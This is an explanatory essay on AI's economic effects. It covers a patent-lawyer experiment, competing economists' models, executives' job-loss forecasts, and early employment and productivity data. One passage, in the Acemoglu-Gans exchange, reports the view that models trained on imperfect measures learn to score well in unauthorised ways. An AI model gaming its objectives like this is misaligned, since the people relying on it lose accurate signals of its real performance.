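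박정환 (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, reports that AI improved patent lawyers' drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after ninety. The researchers equate the first gain with moving up about ten places in a ranking of a hundred lawyers. Dolan (2026), in *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them*, reports that the improvement came mostly from fewer weak drafts. It looked larger for junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, but the difference between juniors and seniors could have been chance.

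On the correction task, senior lawyers who had spent three months with the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't. Juniors showed no average gain, but fewer of them got mediocre scores and more got either poor or good ones. Autor called AI a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

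The junior result is too uncertain to support the second half of that phrase. Of the 91 lawyers who finished the correction task, only 24 were juniors, including just 7 without AI. With groups that small, the margin of error is about 0.9 standard deviations either way, on a rough calculation that ignores statistical adjustments. The juniors could have learned as much as the seniors, or got noticeably worse, and the experiment might still have found no average change. The plan Autor registered beforehand, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), allowed for up to 350 participants. Dropout rates were at least similar, with about two-thirds of each group finishing.

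Even the seniors' gain may not reflect better legal judgement. AI had written the flawed draft, and lawyers with the assistant had just spent three months reading AI's prose. They may have learned to spot its typical mistakes, which is a useful but narrower skill.

Google supplied the assistant, paid the direct costs and conducted the study, and the law firms do regular work for it. Six of the study's seven authors work for Google, and Autor has a fellowship there. Under the registered plan, the AI group was twice as large as the other, partly to meet Google's goals for attracting users. However, Autor and his colleagues registered the plan in advance, the graders came from outside, and a company would be unlikely to choose the finding about juniors to advertise its product.

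The experiment supports the part of Autor's 2024 hope that concerns performance, since less experienced lawyers produced better work with AI. But everyone in it was already a patent lawyer. A direct test would require giving paralegals patents to draft. And if juniors need the AI assistant to do well and don't learn from it, their employer has little reason to pay them as experts.

Junior lawyers may also have less drafting to do. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers at Google and Meta report that experienced attorneys often prefer AI's drafts to human ones in blind tests. Law firms would then need senior lawyers to check the drafts, while giving juniors fewer chances to become senior.

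### How helping low-paid workers can widen inequality

Acemoglu objects on theoretical grounds to the idea that AI will reduce inequality by helping the least skilled most. He argues in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that making low-skilled workers more productive in some of their tasks can increase inequality unless they also get new tasks.

Suppose every patient at a hospital needs one scan and one diagnosis. A hundred technicians can each do 10 scans a day and fifty doctors can each make 20 diagnoses, so the hospital treats 1,000 patients a day. Then AI helps each technician do 15 scans a day but doesn't help the doctors.

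The 100 technicians could now scan 1,500 patients, but the doctors can still diagnose only 1,000. The hospital therefore needs only 67 technicians. The other 33 compete for the remaining jobs, or for jobs elsewhere, and technicians' pay falls. The hospital saves money on scans and will pay more to attract doctors, since they now limit how many patients it can see. AI has made the lower-paid workers 50% more productive and widened the pay gap between them and the doctors.

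The result depends on people needing scans and diagnoses together. If cheap scans became popular for purposes that didn't require a doctor, technicians might benefit. The result also depends on the technicians' tasks staying the same. If AI let them make simple diagnoses, they would relieve the shortage of doctors instead of adding to a surplus of scans.

The objection therefore applies to assistants that speed up what people already do, as in the customer-support study. It applies much less to Autor's example of nurse practitioners, who took on tasks that used to belong to doctors. But software companies can sell such assistants right away, while helping workers take on new tasks requires new training and new laws.

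### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and Autor's views meet in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, which they published with Simon Johnson through the Brookings Institution in February 2026. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable, and they divide technological change into five types. Two are automation and the creation of new tasks, and these are the other three:

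- Labour-augmenting technology makes workers more productive in their existing tasks.
- Capital-augmenting technology improves machines at what they already do.
- Expertise-levelling technology lets less expert workers do more expert work.

They regard only the creation of new tasks as clearly good for workers, because new tasks raise demand for labour and usually call for expertise that is still rare. The technicians in the example above show how labour-augmenting technology can harm workers. Levelling, which Autor hoped for in 2024, is now among the types with mixed effects because it helps newcomers but makes existing experts less scarce.

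Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think companies invest too little in such technology. An employer that automates a task keeps the saved wages. If it creates a task that requires new expertise, much of the benefit goes to the workers as higher pay, and a competitor can hire them away once they have learned the expertise. Developers also tend to continue in the direction they have already taken. The three economists think the industry's ambition to build machines that match people at everything pushes it further towards automation.

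The argument about incentives is persuasive, but it is hard to tell in advance which category a technology will fall into. The assistant in the patent experiment may have raised the seniors' expertise, levelled the juniors' performance and automated part of the drafting at the same time. An official deciding whether to subsidise it as pro-worker would have struggled to classify it even after a three-month trial. Similarly, few people who saw an early CT scanner would have known how many jobs it would create.

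Taxes are easier to change than the direction of research. In 2023 Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson proposed taxing the employment of workers and the ownership of equipment more equally, since American tax law favours equipment. The government could do this without guessing which inventions will help workers. The change would weaken the incentive to automate work that people do almost as cheaply as machines, though it wouldn't create new tasks by itself.

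## Why do AI company leaders, Korinek and Brynjolfsson disagree, and what do the data show?

Several AI company leaders expect AI to displace large numbers of office workers by about 2030, mainly because they think it will soon be able to do whole jobs. The economist Anton Korinek works out what would happen to wages if machines could eventually do everything people do. Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the customer-support study, agrees with Acemoglu that companies need years to reorganise around AI, but expects much larger gains once they have. So far AI has had little visible effect on total employment, though employment has lagged among young people in occupations exposed to AI.

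### What company leaders predict

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He also thought unemployment could reach 10% to 20%, when the American rate was about 4%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) cite the jobs forecast in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to explain why they studied young workers.

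Amodei returned to the subject in a June 2026 policy essay. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), he wrote that large and lasting job losses are quite likely even if governments try to reduce the harm, because they may be inherent in a technology that copies human thinking so broadly. He suggested insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, capital accounts for everyone, much like Autor's hedge, and a universal basic income if demand for human work falls permanently. In November, Puri's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) reported a milder warning from Amodei that AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

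Anthropic has also published three scenarios for the American job market. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, takes her headline figure from them and applies it to a four-year period. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, gave a much shorter timeline, telling the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most tasks people do at a computer within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest.

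Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, the *Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026. He proposes a hard test for AGI, which is whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. His forecast is about what AI will be able to do, not how it will affect jobs. AI could displace many clerks without being close to passing this test, and a system that passed might still take years to reach the average hospital.

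Company leaders have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but they also have reasons to play down job losses. 凤凰网 relays a *Business Insider* report that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have lately talked more about productivity and new opportunities, while their companies prepare to go public.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a significant impact of AI on the American labour market. Amodei's five-year prediction runs until 2030, so this does not refute it yet, although *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents it as a refutation.

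### Acemoglu's reply

In April 2026, Acemoglu rejected Amodei's and Altman's predictions of widespread automation within a few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). He did so partly because he thinks current models aren't reliable enough. He argues that they do badly at too many parts of real work, such as reading a room or connecting ideas from different fields (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

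Acemoglu went further that autumn in questions about AI that he posted on social media. The economist Joshua Gans answered each one and collected the questions and answers in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). Acemoglu suspects that AI companies are building "distorted intelligence" because they train models to do well on measures that can't capture everything people want, and the models learn to score well in ways nobody authorised. He compares the result to "a brittle house of cards" that is more likely to collapse as people demand more of it.

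He was writing about security breaches, but the argument also matters for jobs, because a hospital can hand a technician's work to AI only if the mistakes are rare or easy to catch. Gans replies that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that people have learned to manage other distorted people. Employers already use supervisors and audits to catch human mistakes, so AI needn't be perfect to replace someone. But the comparison with people is weakened by the fact that a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, whereas technicians make different mistakes on different days.

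Slow adoption is a separate reason for doubt. Saccocio and Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argue that companies decide whether to adopt AI based on cost, as in Acemoglu's calculation, rather than on how impressive a demonstration looks. This supports Acemoglu's view as long as AI is expensive to install and check. If those costs fall quickly, then by the same reasoning many companies will switch at about the same time.

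Acemoglu also distrusts the industry's motives. In his July essay, as translated by Huxiu, he blames the industry's enthusiasm for automation on four things: the habit of making money from software and advertising, a concentrated market that keeps newcomers out, an ideological attachment to superhuman machines, and a low opinion of human skills. These could lead company leaders to overestimate how soon AI will replace people, but they don't show that the leaders are wrong.

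Acemoglu does not rule out rapid displacement. In July 2026, he was one of more than 200 researchers and executives who signed a statement saying that AI could bring "large-scale job displacement" as well as major gains in living standards. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also signed it (Hemmadi, 2026, *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI’s impact must be studied*).

### Can AI do an AI researcher's job?

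AI research is a good occupation for testing the argument that jobs are bundles of tasks. A researcher chooses a problem, designs experiments, writes the code, interprets the results and decides what to try next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models could design experiments and draw conclusions from them. They gave each model eight open-ended research problems and had the same separate coding agent run the experiments every time. They compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem, from a group of 24 experts.

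The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the experts to reach the same score, making it 2.3 times as efficient (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost about a thirtieth as much. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration in the models' final scores.

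This is fairly strong evidence against treating an occupation's tasks as separate hurdles, because general-purpose models have become good at several of a researcher's tasks at once. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, so they didn't test whether AI can tell which problems are worth solving. Each problem also had a score to aim for, which makes it closer to what Acemoglu calls an easy-to-learn task. A laboratory could probably employ far fewer people to run experiments before it could do without researchers altogether.

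### What if machines could do every task?

Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a task model like Acemoglu's but follow it to full automation. They order tasks by how much computation a machine would need to perform them. For example, adding up a bill needs very little, while calming a frightened patient may need a great deal. As computers become more powerful, machines can perform increasingly complex tasks.

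Automation then pushes workers into the tasks that remain, where they compete with each other and drive wages down. But companies also build more machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. For example, if every X-ray needs a machine to take the picture and a technician to position the patient, hospitals that buy more machines also need more technicians and have to pay more to attract them.

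Which force is stronger in the long run depends on whether there will always be some tasks that machines can't do. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power halves the share of tasks that only people can do, from 50% to 25%, then 12.5% and so on. The share never reaches zero, and wages can keep rising as long as companies build machines fast enough. If instead there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines that pass it can do all of them. If a robot can position patients for $5 an hour, no hospital will pay a technician $30 to do the same thing, and wages collapse. Wages can start falling even before machines can do every task, if automation displaces people faster than companies build machines.

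Korinek and Suh simulate, but do not predict, full automation within 20 years and, in a more aggressive scenario, within five. The best argument that human abilities have a limit is that a brain can do only a finite amount of computation. Still, people may want a human for some work even when a machine could do it, as Acemoglu expects with psychotherapy. That would preserve some jobs, though perhaps not enough for everyone who wanted one.

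Growth would be very different too. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, output rises in proportion to the number of machines:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

If the economy reinvests 40% of its output, each dollar of machines produces 50 cents a year and 5% of the machines wear out each year, then growth is 40% × 0.50 − 5% = 15% a year. These numbers are illustrative. By comparison, Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by about 0.1% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts, including Acemoglu's and Korinek and Suh's, that range from an extra 0.1% to 30% of growth a year. Over ten years, the lowest would make the economy 1% larger than it would otherwise be, and the highest would make it about 14 times as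 large.

Acemoglu's and Korinek's models differ much less than their estimates do. Acemoglu gets a small gain because he assumes that AI affects less than 5% of tasks, and he accepts that something close to AGI would make huge gains possible. He and Korinek mostly differ over how seriously to take the chance that it arrives soon.

### Do slow tasks hold back growth?

Even if AI automates most tasks, the slowest ones could limit total output. If every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and AI makes tasks accounting for a share *s* of total costs free, the economy can produce 1/(1 − *s*) times as much. Output rises by only 25% if *s* is 20%, doubles if it is 50%, and increases tenfold if it is 90%.

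In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build such weak links into a model based on the history of American industries. In the model, machines gradually take over both production and research, and growth speeds up slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. That is still more than Acemoglu expects, though over a longer period.

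Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026), including Korinek, reach a contrary result by looking at how research in one field helps another. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers develop better software. But new ideas get harder to find, which slows progress in both fields. If automation strengthens the feedback enough to outweigh this slowdown, growth keeps accelerating.

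*TasteVal*'s experiments make automated software research look more plausible, but software is the easiest part of the loop to speed up. A chip factory takes years to build, and AI can't skip the construction. But Jones and Tonetti's result relies on the past, when machines never automated much of the research that improves them. How quickly growth accelerates therefore depends a lot on whether AI can also speed up physical work.

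### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson's disagreement with Acemoglu is mostly about what happens after companies have adapted. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a major new technology can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Companies have to retrain staff and reorganize work, and official statistics count what this costs but mostly miss the value it creates.

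Suppose a hospital's 100 employees treat 1,000 patients a day. Ten of them then spend a year reorganising the hospital around AI, and the other 90 treat only 900 patients a day. Measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten are doing something valuable. When they return to their normal work, the hospital treats 1,200 patients a day. Productivity seems to jump by 33% in a year, but it is really only 20% higher than before the reorganisation. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a J.

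Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that, after correcting for hidden investment in computers and software, American TFP was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures suggested.

Acemoglu cites the J-curve as a reason to expect little from AI within ten years. He also notes in his July essay that electricity took decades to transform factories. Brynjolfsson is more hopeful and concludes that weak early figures may hide investment that will pay off later. Both can be right if the J-curve's rise comes after 2034.

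Economists can use a J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing number, but Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to the end of 2029.

Brynjolfsson doesn't want the gains from AI to come mainly from replacing people. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that workers lose bargaining power when machines imitate people, but keep a share of the gains when machines help them do new things. His view on this is close to Acemoglu and Autor's, though he expects more from AI than Acemoglu does.

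### Productivity so far

American productivity figures don't yet settle the argument. In October 2026 the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global wrote that there were "still no signs of AI boosting productivity growth" and that companies outside the technology industry had gained nothing financially, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). But in February Brynjolfsson had calculated in the *Financial Times* that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and he thought the rising part of the J-curve had begun.

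One good year is weak evidence, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year and statisticians often revise the figures. Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.064% gain a year is almost impossible to confirm this way, because nobody could detect a gain that small. But several more years like 2025, with AI as the likely cause, would show that his forecast was far too low.

### Employment so far

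The newest employment studies find changes in who gets hired but no fall in the total number of jobs. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, compares French occupations by their exposure to AI. Since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the more exposed occupations. But fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment at companies that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other companies. This counts against the claim that AI is already causing mass layoffs, at least in France.

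Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on recent graduates' unemployment in the United States in June, July and August 2026. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households, to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment and no significant rise relative to either group. When they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher but still showed no significant increase.

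The main evidence on the other side comes from Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no widespread job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 15% on the same measure, according to 冷眸 (2026) in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作*. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

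The 19% measures how far employment among these young people has fallen behind the less exposed group, not the share who lost their jobs to AI. For example, if both groups start with 100 workers and the less exposed group grows to 110, a 19% gap leaves the exposed group with about 89. That group has lost 11 jobs and missed the ten that the other group gained. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues find that the gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. They also find that employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, and held steady or grew where AI mostly helps workers. This fits the distinction Acemoglu and Autor make between automation and task complementarity.

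AI may not have caused the whole gap. Interest rates began rising in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs can reduce hiring. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues account for exposure to interest rates, and when they exclude technology companies. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the groups had begun to diverge before generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The three economists therefore call their findings early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect.

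Their results can be consistent with Fairlie and Wu's, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Autor worries about this kind of loss, where the graduate still has a job but not one that pays for expertise. 冷眸 adds that young people used to develop judgement by doing searches and first drafts, which AI now does.

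Few workers report having lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while 6% had found a job that didn't exist before AI and 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. If the 3% holds for the whole workforce, nearly 5 million people have lost a job to AI since 2023, but American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The survey misses jobs that companies never advertised, and workers may not know why they lost a job.

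A survey of executives suggests that AI may have larger effects in the next few years. In *Firm Data on AI*, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the companies used AI, but more than 80% said it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, though they may be wrong about both. The job losses they expect are much smaller than those Amodei forecasts. The productivity gain they expect is about twice what Acemoglu expects over ten years, but their figure is for output per worker and his is for TFP.

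The most precise evidence of small effects comes from Denmark, but it is also the oldest. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to government records. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development. Using AI chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or hours, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time. Acemoglu's inputs imply a saving of about 1.2% of labour costs across the economy (4.6% × 27%), so 3% among users in highly exposed occupations fits his forecast quite well. But these workers were using the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, not agents that can carry out a long series of tasks on their own.
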